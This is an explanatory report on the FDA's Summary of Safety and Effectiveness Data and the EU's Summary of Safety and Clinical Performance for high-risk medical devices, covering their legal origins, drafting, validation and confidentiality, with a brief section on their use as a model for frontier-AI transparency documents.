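# Public safety summaries for medical devices: the FDA's SSED, the EU's SSCP, and their use as a model for frontier AI

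## What are the SSED and the SSCP, and why were they created?

The Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED) and the Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance (SSCP) are public documents about high-risk medical devices, such as heart valves and pacemakers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues an SSED when it decides whether a manufacturer may sell such a device. In the European Union, the manufacturer writes the SSCP, and a notified body (an organisation that assesses devices for a fee) checks it. Both documents describe how the device performed and what harm it caused in studies.

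Regulators see far more than either summary contains. An application to the FDA includes laboratory results, trial protocols, tables drawn from every patient's record, and the report forms of all participants who died or dropped out. It also describes the manufacturing process in enough detail for an expert to judge the quality control. The FDA's guide for applicants, *PMA Application Contents*, lists all of this and supplies a model cover letter in which the applicant claims confidentiality for the data and even for the existence of the application. European law also protects the manufacturer's file. Hulstaert, Pouppez and colleagues (2023) argue in *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe* that this secrecy hinders evidence-based decisions about new implants.

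A surgeon choosing between two implants can find out that both passed review, but not necessarily on what evidence. Publishing the whole file would solve this, but it would also give competitors the manufacturing methods and very expensive trial data. The United States in 1976 and the EU in 2017 both chose a summary instead.

### Device classes and routes to market in the United States

American law sorts devices into three classes by how much regulation it takes to give reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. The White House's *S510 Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (1976), the file that went to President Ford with the bill, describes the classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration of the manufacturer, record-keeping and good manufacturing practice. For class II, the 1976 law added performance standards. Class III covers devices when too little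 is known to be sure that those measures would suffice, and the device supports or sustains life, matters substantially for preventing damage to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

A new class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires the manufacturer to submit evidence, usually from clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need the FDA's permission go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, this involves comparing the two devices' performance characteristics, does not usually require clinical data, and tends to be much cheaper and faster than a PMA.

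Device classes do not correspond exactly to review routes. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), most class I devices have been exempt from 510(k) review since 1997, and the route mainly serves class II devices. But 25 types of class III device could still use it when the institute's committee reported, and the committee wanted the FDA to end that as soon as possible.

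The SSED belongs to the PMA route. The FDA must complete one whenever it approves or denies an original PMA or a "panel-track" supplement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) defines a PMA supplement as an application to change an approved device. The panel-track kind covers a significant change in design or performance, or a new use, that needs substantial clinical data to support it. A device cleared through 510(k) gets no SSED, even if it is an implant.

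### The 1976 Amendments

Before 1976, the FDA could not require device makers to provide evidence before sale. It could for drugs, and it sometimes got around the limit by classifying a device as a drug, as it did with soft contact lenses. Otherwise, under a 1938 law, it had to wait until a device was on the market and then usually go to court. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975) describes how the agency took five years and about half a million dollars to remove Relaxicisor, a slimming machine that sent electric shocks through the muscles. It also cites Diapulse, a heat-generating machine that its maker promoted for a range of conditions without valid data, which lasted from the first seizure in 1965 until an injunction in 1972.

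The drafters of the 1938 law had simple products in mind, such as trusses and surgical instruments, and an expert could generally see whether one worked. By the 1970s hospitals were using pacemakers, dialysis machines and artificial heart valves, and the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare observed that many devices had become so intricate that skilled health professionals could not tell whether a device was defective. The committee gave this as a reason for premarket review. It is also a fairly good reason to publish a summary, because a cardiologist who can't judge a valve by examining it has to rely on someone else's test results.

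In 1969 the Nixon administration asked a group under Theodore Cooper, director of the National Heart and Lung Institute, to study the problem. Its September 1970 report proposed the three device classes that Congress later adopted in modified form, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010). The Cooper Committee also searched the scientific literature and found about 10,000 injuries from devices, 731 of them fatal. Heart valves accounted for 512 of the deaths, and intrauterine contraceptive devices for 8,000 of the injuries. The counts don't show how often devices caused injuries, and a literature search misses injuries that nobody wrote up.

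Congress eventually acted at least partly because of the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device that two million American women had used before its dangers became known. Tarver (2026), writing as head of the FDA's device centre in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*, says that concern about the device's adverse effects spurred interest in legislation. At a Senate hearing in January 1975, every witness, including the FDA's commissioner, testified that a device law could have prevented many of the deaths and much of the illness they attributed to the Shield.

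Congress enacted the Medical Device Amendments as *Public Law 94-295* (1976) on 28 May 1976. Two of the provisions, both in the new section 520 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, pull against each other:

- Section 520(c) makes confidential any information from manufacturers that freedom-of-information law already exempts as trade secrets or confidential commercial information.
- Section 520(h) orders the government to make public a "detailed summary" of the safety and effectiveness information on which it based its decision. The duty applies when the FDA approves an application, denies one, or withdraws an approval. The summary must come out when the order does, and it must cover any adverse effects on health.

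Congress mostly favoured secrecy. Release under section 520(h) remains subject to section 520(c), so the duty to summarise does not make the file itself public. Competitors also could not use the published information to establish the safety or effectiveness of their own devices. Congress later loosened this restriction for the FDA, but not for competitors. Under the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, the agency may use the data in an approved application after six years when it approves or reclassifies another device, except for manufacturing methods and other trade secrets. It may also use the public summaries as evidence for the same purposes.

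There is little sign that anyone in 1976 thought of the summary as a major part of the reform. The budget office's memorandum in the White House file gives it one line in a list of eleven general provisions, next to the rules on custom devices and committee meeting transcripts.

### The CE mark and the European file

EU law sorts medical devices into four risk classes, which the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes as class I (low risk), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) and III (high). No European agency corresponds to the FDA's device centre. The manufacturer puts the CE mark on its own product to declare that it meets the legal requirements. For riskier devices, the manufacturer must first obtain a certificate from a notified body, which assesses the technical documentation, the manufacturer's full and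 confidential file on the device. Each notified body is designated by a member state and paid by the manufacturer. Many notified bodies are for-profit companies. The European Commission counted 51 notified bodies for medical devices in December 2025.

A doctor can infer less from a CE mark than from an FDA approval. To get a CE mark, a manufacturer has to show that the device is safe, that it performs as intended, and that its benefits acceptably outweigh its risks. The manufacturer does not have to show effectiveness in the American sense, which generally requires testing the device against a relevant comparator, for example in a randomised trial. This is why the SSED's title refers to "effectiveness" and the SSCP's to "clinical performance". Hulstaert and colleagues point out that the evidence for a CE mark need not come from the device itself. If a new device is "equivalent" to an older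 one in its technical, biological and clinical characteristics, the manufacturer can rely on published data about the older one.

The same study reviewed the Belgian public insurer's assessments of 18 novel implants and invasive devices from 2018 to mid-2019. Manufacturers claimed the highest level of added clinical benefit for 12 of them. Only seven applications included a randomised trial of the device itself, two more cited a randomised trial of a different device, and four had no data beyond twelve months. The sample is small and from one country, and the assessors' reports gave little detail, so these proportions deserve little weight. But companies applying for reimbursement have every reason to submit their best evidence.

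### The scandals behind the 2017 Regulation

The directives that governed European devices until 2021 did not require anyone to publish clinical data when a device entered the market. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), changed that in part. Watson and Richmond (2024), in *EU's Medical Device Expert Panels*, trace the stricter rules at least partly to two widely reported failures:

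- **PIP breast implants.** The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with industrial-grade silicone, and patients suffered injuries.
- **Metal-on-metal hips.** In these artificial joints a metal ball turns in a metal socket. They shed tiny metal particles into the surrounding tissue, and too many of them failed.

A public summary might not have prevented either failure. PIP hid the silicone from its notified body, so a summary based on the technical documentation would have repeated the false account. Transparency might have helped more with the hips, because a surgeon who saw how little long-term evidence there was might have chosen an older design. But Watson and Richmond argue that both failures came from bad design or substandard materials, which engineering or toxicological tests might have caught more readily than clinical trials. A summary focused on clinical results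 could miss such problems.

The EU responded mainly by tightening the rules on evidence and on notified bodies, and it also required some information to be published. Article 32 of the MDR requires an SSCP for implantable and class III devices, except custom-made and investigational ones. The manufacturer must set out the main facts about safety and performance, the results of its clinical evaluation, and where the device stands relative to the alternatives. Hulstaert and colleagues note that misleading information can be grounds for legal action. The rest of the file remains confidential.

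The MDR took effect on 26 May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Many devices certified under the old directives may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, so the new requirements are reaching the market gradually. Hulstaert and colleagues wrote in 2023 that EUDAMED, the EU database where the public is supposed to find the SSCPs, was facing years of delay.

### The two documents side by side

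The biggest difference is in who writes. The FDA calls the SSED its own document and includes its own analysis of the evidence, although a well-made summary in the manufacturer's application can serve as the basis for it. The SSCP is the manufacturer's account throughout. The notified body performs what the MDR calls validation: it checks that the SSCP has all the required elements and agrees with the current technical documentation. (In December 2025 the Commission proposed to end validation as a separate step.)

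| | SSED (United States) | SSCP (European Union) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices covered | Devices on the PMA route, mostly class III; none that enter through 510(k) clearance | Implantable and class III devices, except custom-made and investigational ones |
| First drafter | The FDA, which can build on the applicant's own summary | The manufacturer |
| Checker | The FDA itself | A notified body, which the manufacturer pays |
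| Whose account it is | The regulator's | The manufacturer's |
| Place of publication | The FDA's online PMA database | EUDAMED |
| Audience | The public in general, with no separate version for patients | The device's intended users and, where relevant, patients |
| Updating | A new SSED for each panel-track supplement; no regular revision | At least yearly, where new data call for it |

### Why the format interests people who write rules for AI

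A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Its developer typically publishes a system card at release, which reports on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Some researchers and policymakers also want developers to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of the evidence behind these documents stays inside the company. Some of it is commercially valuable, as with devices, and some would be dangerous to publish, because a model's full results on tests of cyberattack or weapons knowledge could help an attacker. People who write rules for AI face a problem much like the one Congress faced in 1976, and the two device summaries are worked examples of how to handle it. The SSCP is more tempting to copy because the developer drafts it, so a government would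 not need an agency with enough specialists to write every summary.

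## How is the FDA's summary drafted, edited and published?

The FDA has the final say over the text of an SSED, but the company that makes the device often writes the first draft. On its page for applicants, the FDA states that it develops the SSED and that the applicant is not responsible for completing or submitting one. *Premarket Approval Applications (PMA) and Humanitarian Device Exemptions (HDE)*, a 2021 slide deck by Zielinski Duggan, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, calls the SSED an "FDA document" and then adds "But company drafts".

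### The company's summary and the draft SSED

Section 814.20 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires every PMA to include a summary, which the FDA suggests should be about 10 to 15 pages long. The applicant describes the device, the patients it is for, the alternative treatments and the device's marketing history, including every country where it was withdrawn from the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness. For each study, the summary covers the objective, design, analysis and findings, whether or not the findings favour the device. It ends with the applicant's argument that the data give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

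An SSED covers nearly the same topics, so a company can turn one into the other with little trouble. Zielinski Duggan lists an SSED among the standard contents of a PMA. She tells companies that submit their application in modules, over roughly a year, to include an SSED with each module. In the final module, the SSED is a compilation of the executive summaries.

The FDA warns applicants against biased presentation and promotional claims in the summary section. Zielinski Duggan advises companies to submit a clinical section and summary that are "persuasively presented". A text can be both fair and persuasive, but a company that expects the FDA to build on its draft has reason to choose carefully which results come first and how to phrase the bad ones.

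The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness (SSED) Template* instructs the agency's reviewers to reformat such a draft to match the template. The staff who oversee PMAs send back any SSED that doesn't match. The FDA says it does this to give companies a level playing field. The finished document must be a "reasoned, objective, and balanced" account of the evidence for and against the device, with no claims that the clinical results fail to support.

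These instructions establish who controls the final text, but they don't require a reviewer to write the clinical sections from scratch. The template also has no line stating who wrote the first draft, so readers can't tell which sentences the company drafted, except in the few places where the template calls for the FDA's own assessment.

### From filing to a decision

The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the current procedure in *§ 814.44 Procedures for review of a PMA*. The FDA has 180 days from filing to decide, or longer if the applicant makes a major amendment. Zielinski Duggan estimates that it takes about a year in practice. Within around the first 100 days, the FDA can meet the applicant to discuss deficiencies. Before approval, it inspects the factory and, if the application includes clinical data, the company and some of the doctors who ran the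 trial. These inspections let the agency check the submitted data against the original records, which a reader of the SSED cannot do.

The FDA can end its review with an order that approves the device or denies approval. It can also send one of two letters first. An "approvable" letter lists the information or conditions that would secure approval, while a "not approvable" letter describes the deficiencies and, where practical, how to fix them. The applicant can respond to either letter by amending the application, asking for a review or withdrawing it.

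According to eCFR's *§ 814.45 Denial of approval of a PMA*, the FDA denies approval only after it has sent one of these letters and the applicant has amended without success, refused to amend, or petitioned for review. The FDA has to publish an SSED after an approval or a denial, but not after a withdrawal, so a company that expects a denial can prevent publication by withdrawing its application first.

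### The template's 17 headings

The template is a form for reviewers to fill in. Red text gives them instructions, which they delete before publication, and black text supplies standard wording. Twelve of the headings need little explanation:

| Heading | Required content |
| --- | --- |
| I. General information | Names of the device and applicant, application number, dates of any panel recommendation and of approval, and any priority or "breakthrough" status |
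| II. Indications for use | The condition and patients the device is for, in the exact words of the final labelling and approval order |
| III. Contraindications | Situations in which nobody should use the device, limited to known hazards |
| IV. Warnings and precautions | One sentence that refers the reader to the labelling |
| V. Device description | What the device is, what it does and its main components, preferably with a picture |
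| VI. Alternative practices and procedures | All approved medical and surgical alternatives, but no experimental ones |
| VII. Marketing history | Foreign countries where the company has sold the device, and any withdrawal over safety or effectiveness |
| IX. Non-clinical studies | Each laboratory and animal test, with its purpose, method, pass mark and result, but no trade secrets |
| XI. Financial disclosure | How many trial investigators worked for the company or had a financial interest, and whether this casts doubt on the data |
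| XII. Supplemental clinical information (optional) | Foreign data, published literature, and departures from the trial protocol or possible biases |
| XVI. Approval specifications | References to the labelling and the approval order |
| XVII. References | Works that the SSED cites |

Under heading XII, the template lets the reviewer decide whether to include protocol departures and biases, though a careful reader would want to know about them in every trial. Heading XI is stricter. Where investigators had disclosable interests, the standard text states that the FDA used statistical analyses to check whether those interests affected the outcome. If they raised doubts, the reviewer must describe the remedy, such as an audit or the exclusion of a trial site.

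### The clinical study and the adverse effects

Heading X, on the primary clinical studies, is the core of the document. Most of it concerns the pivotal study, the main clinical study supporting the approval. Smaller pilot studies can get less detail. The reviewer reports when doctors treated the patients, how many patients and sites took part, how the study assigned patients to treatments, who knew which treatment each patient had received, and what the comparison group was. The section also covers the statistical plan, the reasons for the sample size, the criteria for admitting patients and the schedule of follow-up visits.

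The summary then describes the study's endpoints, which are the outcomes it measured. The primary endpoint, fixed in advance, determines whether the study succeeds. The FDA tells reviewers to include endpoints that are clinically meaningful and contributed to the decision, and to define success both for a single patient and for the study as a whole. This instruction does not require them to report every endpoint in the protocol. A reviewer might reasonably omit a secondary endpoint that the device missed, on the grounds that it played no part in the decision, although the general instruction to report negative outcomes favors including it.

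A subsection called "accountability" shows how many enrolled patients were still available for analysis at the final visit. Suppose a study enrols 300 people, 240 attend the last visit, and the device has worked in 216 of them. The success rate is 90% among those who came back, but it would be 72% among everyone enrolled if the device failed in all 60 missing patients. The reviewer must therefore define each group used in the analysis. An intent-to-treat analysis counts patients in the group to which the study assigned them, whatever happened afterwards. A per-protocol analysis generally counts only those who followed the plan.

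The results follow, with a p-value for each primary outcome if the study's statistical method produces one. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the device made no difference.) The template also calls for the FDA's clinical assessment of whether the effectiveness rates are acceptable. This is one of the few places where the agency gives its opinion of a specific result.

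The reviewer compares the sex, age, race and ethnicity of the study's patients with those of Americans who have the disease. The SSED must state whether the study was large enough to detect differences between demographic groups, and must also state if nobody did a subgroup analysis. If the FDA relied on adult data to approve a device for children, the reviewer explains why that was appropriate.

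The summary covers adverse effects under two headings. Heading VIII lists the harms that might reasonably occur if enough people received the device, including harms known from similar products. The list can draw on unpublished sources, and it doesn't have to include frequencies unless the reviewer thinks doctors or patients need them to make a decision. Heading X covers the harms that occurred in the study, with the number and rate of each, in descending order of clinical importance. The FDA recommends presenting them alongside the harms in the comparison group. The reviewer must also give the cause and number of any device failures, and describe any design change the company made because of adverse events during the study.

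The reviewer may include only events above a cut-off, such as those that occurred in more than 1% or more than 5% of patients. In a trial of 200 people, a 1% cut-off would exclude anything that happened to one or two of them. If surgeons later implanted the device in 50,000 people, a complication that occurs in 0.5% of patients would affect about 250. The FDA asks reviewers to think about rare events when a device is novel and its study is small, but it leaves the decision to them.

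### The panel, the benefit-risk conclusion and the decision

For some devices, especially the first of their kind, the FDA consults a panel of outside experts. It can choose to do so, and it must if the applicant asks, unless the application largely repeats information that a panel has already reviewed. The panel meets in public and votes on whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe, whether there is reasonable assurance that it is effective, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA doesn't have to follow the panel's votes.

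Heading XIII gives the tally of each vote and a link to the meeting summary. If the FDA rejected any of the panel's recommendations, the reviewer must explain why and describe how the agency or the company resolved the issues the panel raised. This may be the most useful part of an SSED for someone who suspects the FDA was too lenient, because here the agency has to answer named experts who disagreed in public.

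If a device skipped the panel, its summary instead has a standard sentence saying that the application substantially duplicated information the panel had seen before. Under section 814.44, a device can also skip the panel because the applicant didn't ask for one and the FDA saw no need for one.

Under heading XIV, the reviewer draws conclusions about the device's effectiveness and safety, then weighs its benefits against its harms. The reviewer summarises the type, size, probability and duration of the benefits, and the severity, type, rate and duration of the harms. The reviewer also considers how well the company designed and ran the study, how far its results apply to other patients, how serious the disease is, what alternatives exist and how much risk patients will accept. The template has no formula for combining these factors, so the conclusion is a judgement, and a reader can accept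 all the numbers and still disagree with it.

The reviewer either describes the patient perspectives that the FDA considered or states, in a standard sentence, that patient perspectives were not part of the basis for the decision. The reviewer then ends the benefit-risk section with the template's wording that the data support the conclusion that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. The template has no equivalent wording for a denial, so it is in effect a form for explaining favourable decisions.

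Heading XV states that decision. It gives the date on which the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health issued the approval order, lists any clinical conditions of approval (such as a further study after the device goes on sale), and states that the factory passed inspection.

### Publication and confidentiality

Under section 814.44(d), the FDA posts a notice of approval on its website. The notice must state that a detailed summary is available online and that readers can request copies. The FDA puts the SSED in the PMA database with the rest of the approval package.

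Section 814.9, in the eCFR, governs disclosure of the rest of the file. Before approval, the FDA cannot reveal that an application exists unless the company or someone else has already made it public. If the application is publicly known, the FDA may release a summary of part of the data before its decision, but only if it is relevant to public consideration of a specific pending issue.

Once the FDA has approved or denied the application, more of the file becomes available:

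- study protocols, unless the company shows that they are trade secrets or confidential commercial information
- adverse reaction reports and consumer complaints, after the FDA removes commercial secrets and private medical details
- correspondence about the application and written summaries of oral discussions, subject to the general disclosure rules
- safety and effectiveness data that were already public

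The FDA does not release the remaining safety and effectiveness data while the approval stands, unless it moves the device into a lower class. The data can become public if the company abandons or withdraws the application, or if the FDA denies or withdraws approval and all appeals are over. Even then, trade secrets and confidential commercial information remain protected. The public therefore has a better claim to detailed data on a rejected or withdrawn device than on an approved device in use, for which the SSED is the main substitute. Manufacturing methods, sales figures and quantitative formulas are harder still to obtain, whatever happens to the application.

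### Challenging an approval

Under section 515 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, any interested person can ask the FDA to reconsider an approval through one of two procedures. In the first, the FDA holds a formal hearing unless it finds that the petition lacks good cause. In the second, it refers the application to a committee of experts other than the original panel. This committee cannot include full-time federal employees who administer the Act, and it studies the data independently. The FDA must publish the committee's report, then affirm or reverse the approval and give reasons.

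The second procedure is surprisingly strong in principle, because the committee can see data that the petitioner can't. But the petitioner will probably have to find grounds for a challenge in the SSED, the panel meeting or the published literature. Both procedures concern the approval itself, and neither gives an outsider a way to have a misleading sentence in an SSED corrected.

### False statements in an application

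An SSED is only as reliable as the data in the application, and the FDA has strong powers against applicants who falsify that data. According to the eCFR, even silence or an omission can count as a false statement of material fact if it would lead a reasonable person to a particular conclusion about safety or effectiveness, whether or not the applicant intended to mislead. A PMA legally includes all the information submitted with it, so a false statement in a company's draft SSED should count as well.

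The FDA can act on a false statement at each stage. It may refuse to file the application, as FDA's *PMA Review Process* explains, or deny approval later. If the FDA discovers the falsehood after approval, it can withdraw the approval after offering the company an informal hearing. eCFR's *§ 814.46 Withdrawal of approval of a PMA* then requires the FDA to publish a notice in the Federal Register and make another detailed summary available to the public.

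The agency's broader policy grew out of investigations into the generic drug industry, which began in 1988 and found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities and eleven companies had falsified data. FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991) sets out the policy, which also covers medical devices. If wrongdoing casts serious doubt on a company's data, the FDA ordinarily checks the company's other pending applications and generally delays scientific review of them until it has finished. A company that submitted fraudulent data ordinarily can't just replace the data. It has to file a new application that identifies the false parts, and its chief executive or another top official should certify that the new application is true. The FDA may also seek recalls, seizures, injunctions, civil penalties and criminal prosecution.

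Companies can also face claims from the government as a customer. Skadden's *The Nucleus* (2023) describes a theory under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding federal programmes. Under this theory, bills to federal health programmes for a device may be false claims if the FDA would not have approved the device had it known the truth. The Justice Department has supported the theory. In a 2021 case against Medtronic, a federal appeals court let it proceed only for products that would not have been on the market for any other medical use without the allegedly fraudulent approval.

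These penalties depend on someone discovering the falsehood, and sometimes the company itself may not know about it. In February 2024 the FDA warned the industry that fraudulent and unreliable laboratory data was becoming more common in device submissions. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Medical device manufacturers must remain vigilant to ensure data integrity* reports that the agency told companies to vet the outside firms that test their devices and to verify all results independently before submitting them.

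### The FDA's other public summaries

Most devices that the FDA reviews never get an SSED. A company that uses 510(k) clearance can write a 510(k) summary, which the FDA publishes within 30 days of finding the device substantially equivalent to its predicate, according to the eCFR. Under eCFR's *§ 807.92 Content and format of a 510(k) summary*, the company identifies the predicate, compares the two devices' technology and intended use, and briefly discusses any tests that the equivalence decision relied on. The company may describe the device much as its promotional material would, whereas the FDA tells PMA applicants to keep promotional claims out of their summaries. The company remains the summary's author, though it can amend the text to fix problems that reviewers point out until the FDA makes its decision.

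A company can instead file a 510(k) statement, which contains no evidence. Under the template wording in FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k) Statement*, the company commits to supply the safety and effectiveness information in its submission to anyone who asks, within 30 days.

Two smaller routes have their own summaries. De Novo classification is for new types of device that have no predicate but don't need the full PMA process. The humanitarian device exemption is for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. A humanitarian device needs evidence of safety and "probable benefit" but not of effectiveness, and its clinical study is typically smaller.

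| Document | Whose account it is | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSED | The FDA's, often built on a company draft | The evidence and reasoning behind a PMA decision |
| 510(k) summary | The company's | A comparison with the predicate and a brief discussion of any tests |
| 510(k) statement | The company's | A promise to supply information on request |
| De Novo decision summary | The FDA's, to judge by its title | A summary that the FDA posts with the letter granting the request |
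| Summary of safety and probable benefit | Probably the FDA's, since the process resembles a PMA; the company submits a version with its application | The evidence on a humanitarian device |

A reader who wants an independent view of the evidence should therefore give a 510(k) summary less weight than an SSED. However, Zielinski Duggan notes that once the FDA has cleared a device, the public can obtain the 510(k) submission itself, minus proprietary information. She estimates that only 10–15% of 510(k) submissions include clinical data, so the file may contain little about patients.

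## How is the European summary drafted, validated and published?

The manufacturer writes the European summary, and a notified body checks and uploads it. Article 32 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the MDR, sets out this process. The EU has amended the MDR several times since 2017 but has not changed Article 32.

Most of the working detail comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Summary of safety and clinical performance* (2022), also known as MDCG 2019-9 Rev.1. The group consists of representatives of all the member states, and a Commission representative chairs it. The guide's first version came out on 27 September 2019, according to the industry association MedTech Europe's *Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance guidance published* (2019). The guide is not legally binding. The group uses "shall" where the MDR imposes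 a duty and "should" for its own reading of the law, so a company can depart from a "should" without necessarily breaking any rule, though its notified body may still object.

### Devices that need a summary

Article 32 applies to implants and class III devices, with a few exceptions. Under the MDR, a device is implantable if it goes wholly inside the body, or replaces the surface of the eye or a layer of tissue such as skin, and is meant to stay there after the procedure. A device that goes only partly into the body also counts if it is meant to stay for at least 30 days. The definition covers dental fillings and surgical staples as well as pacemakers. Some class III devices, such as certain catheters used inside the heart, are not implants.

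Tests on samples from the body, such as HIV tests, fall under a separate EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Under this law, manufacturers write a Summary of Safety and Performance (SSP), the counterpart to the SSCP, for tests in the two highest of four risk classes. As with the SSCP, the manufacturer drafts the summary, a notified body validates it, and it is published in EUDAMED. The contents differ because a test harms people mainly by giving wrong results. The manufacturer summarises how well the test performs, for instance how often it misses an infection, and explains how the test's readings relate to a reference standard.

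### Required contents

Every SSCP must contain eight items. The guide fills in what each should include:

| Article 32 requires | The guide adds |
| --- | --- |
| Identity of the device and manufacturer, with registration codes | Trade names, risk class, year of the first CE certificate and name of the notified body |
| Intended purpose, indications, contraindications and target populations | Stage or severity of the disease, and whether the device is for adults, children or newborns |
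| Description of the device, its earlier versions and anything intended for use with it | Materials that touch the patient's tissue, and the reasons for changes from earlier versions |
| Diagnostic or therapeutic alternatives | How their benefits and risks compare with the device's |
| Harmonised standards and common specifications that the manufacturer applied | The edition of each, and whether the manufacturer applied all of it |
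| Summary of the clinical evaluation and relevant follow-up after sale | The design, results and limitations of each study |
| Suggested profile and training for users | Any compulsory training |
| Remaining risks, side effects, warnings and precautions | How often harms occur over a stated period, and any corrective action on devices already sold |

(Harmonised standards and common specifications are technical rules that a manufacturer can follow to show that its device meets the law.)

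The guide ends with a template that the group recommends but cannot impose, although the Commission can set the format by law. The template puts the risks before the clinical evidence instead of at the end of the list.

### Drafting from the file

The manufacturer should take everything in the SSCP from the technical documentation, including the risk management file, the clinical evaluation report, and the plans and reports on follow-up after sale, so that the notified body can check each statement against these documents. If the manufacturer never studied how an implant performs after five years, it can only state in the SSCP that the data are missing.

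The Medical Device Coordination Group asks for a summary of every clinical investigation conducted on the device before it received the CE mark. For each one, the manufacturer should give the design, length of follow-up, primary and secondary endpoints, criteria for including patients, number enrolled and results. It should also state how complete the follow-up was, as a percentage, and any limitation that might cast doubt on the findings, such as the loss of many patients to follow-up. The summary then covers published studies, patient registries and follow-up after sale. The Group's guide requires an objective and balanced account of all available clinical data, including unfavourable and inconclusive results.

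If the notified body accepted the device based on its equivalence to another, the SSCP should state this and name the other device and its manufacturer. It should also state whether that device has its own SSCP in EUDAMED. If it doesn't, the manufacturer should summarise and clearly label the other device's data. The statement of equivalence may be the most useful one in the document for a surgeon, because a CE mark alone doesn't show that the trial patients received a different implant.

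Another recommendation is that the manufacturer use the SSCP to describe the documented benefit and success rate behind every clinical claim it makes in its instructions, advertising or other promotional material. For example, a doctor who hears from a sales representative that an implant halves recovery time should be able to find the supporting figure in the SSCP. The manufacturer should also list planned and ongoing studies, any unanswered questions about the use of the device, and how it will investigate them.

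Because the MDR defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, the group concludes that the SSCP must give numbers for harms, and it asks for a time period with each one. A failure rate of 4% would be alarming one year after surgery but might be good after fifteen. The manufacturer should also explain where the numbers come from. A study that follows patients at fixed intervals will find more problems than a company will find by waiting for complaints, so the manufacturer must disclose any use of spontaneous reports and allow for significant under-reporting.

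### Professionals, patients and promotion

Article 32 requires the SSCP to be clear to the device's intended users and, where relevant, to patients. The group therefore says that every SSCP should have a part for health professionals or other intended users, followed by a separate part for patients if the device is an implant that comes with an implant card (a record of the device for the patient to keep) or a class III device that patients use directly. Products without a medical purpose that the MDR regulates also need a patient part whenever they need an SSCP. For other devices, the manufacturer decides whether to include one.

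In the patient part, the manufacturer should assume that readers have no medical education and don't know how clinical research works. It should put the everyday term first, with the medical term in brackets. The patient part covers most of the same topics in less detail and leaves out the list of standards. It should explain how new the technology is, whether the evidence comes from the device itself or from an equivalent one, and what to do about a suspected side effect. The guide warns against misleading readers about the strength of the evidence, including by omission.

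The group recommends a readability test, for example on lay people, but lets the manufacturer choose the method. It sets no pass mark and does not ask the manufacturer to publish the result. A manufacturer could therefore technically meet the recommendation by testing the text on a few of its own office staff.

The manufacturer may add other information from the technical documentation if the text stays readable and the addition contains nothing promotional. The guide doesn't define "promotional". The ban clearly covers superlatives and slogans, but it is much less clear whether a company may open its overall summary with the best result from its most favourable trial.

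### Languages and upload

No single language would reach every doctor and patient in the EU. The guide therefore calls for translations into the languages that each country accepts where the manufacturer plans to sell the device, plus an English version if English isn't already among them. The steps for a typical class III device are:

1. The manufacturer drafts the SSCP in a language that the notified body accepts, and submits it with the application for a certificate.
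2. The notified body validates that version, known as the "master", and uploads it to EUDAMED together with the certificate.
3. If the master isn't in English, the manufacturer supplies an English translation within 90 days. The notified body uploads it within 15 days of receiving it.
4. Before selling the device in a country, the manufacturer checks that EUDAMED holds the SSCP and the translations which that country needs. The instructions for use must tell readers where to find it.

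The notified body validates only the master version of the summary. It also uploads the translations, but the manufacturer is responsible for their accuracy. A Portuguese patient may well be reading a translation that nobody outside the company has compared with the master. The revision history at the end of the professionals' part should at least state which language the notified body validated.

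A draft Rev.2 of the guide, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Summary of safety and clinical performance* (2024), would take the notified body out of the translation work and have manufacturers upload translations once EUDAMED allowed it. Manufacturers would also upload any SSCP still awaiting validation, a task that Rev.1 gives to the notified body. The English version would become optional, which would make it harder to compare devices across countries. The draft still has Xs in place of its month of issue, and it is unclear whether the group ever adopted it, so Rev.1 is the safer guide to current practice.

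### What validation tests

The group defines validation in a single sentence. A notified body has validated an SSCP when it has assessed that the draft:

- includes all the required elements
- presents them accurately
- agrees with the most current version of the relevant documents in the technical documentation

If the clinical evaluation report records 12 strokes among 200 patients and the draft SSCP gives 10, the notified body should catch the mismatch during validation. It should also catch a draft that leaves out a whole trial. But suppose the company ran a trial with no comparison group and described the results as strong evidence in its clinical evaluation report. An SSCP that repeats the phrase is consistent with the report. The notified body may challenge the claim when it reviews the report itself, but the definition of validation does not require it to reassess the evidence.

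Emphasis is harder to check. The SSCP must be objective and summarise unfavourable data adequately, so a notified body could refuse a draft as inaccurate if it gives a bad result too little prominence. The group offers no test for when a factually correct summary becomes unbalanced, and two notified bodies could reasonably disagree. The definition also doesn't mention clarity. Article 32 requires the summary to be clear, but it is uncertain whether a notified body would refuse one that was complete and correct but unclear.

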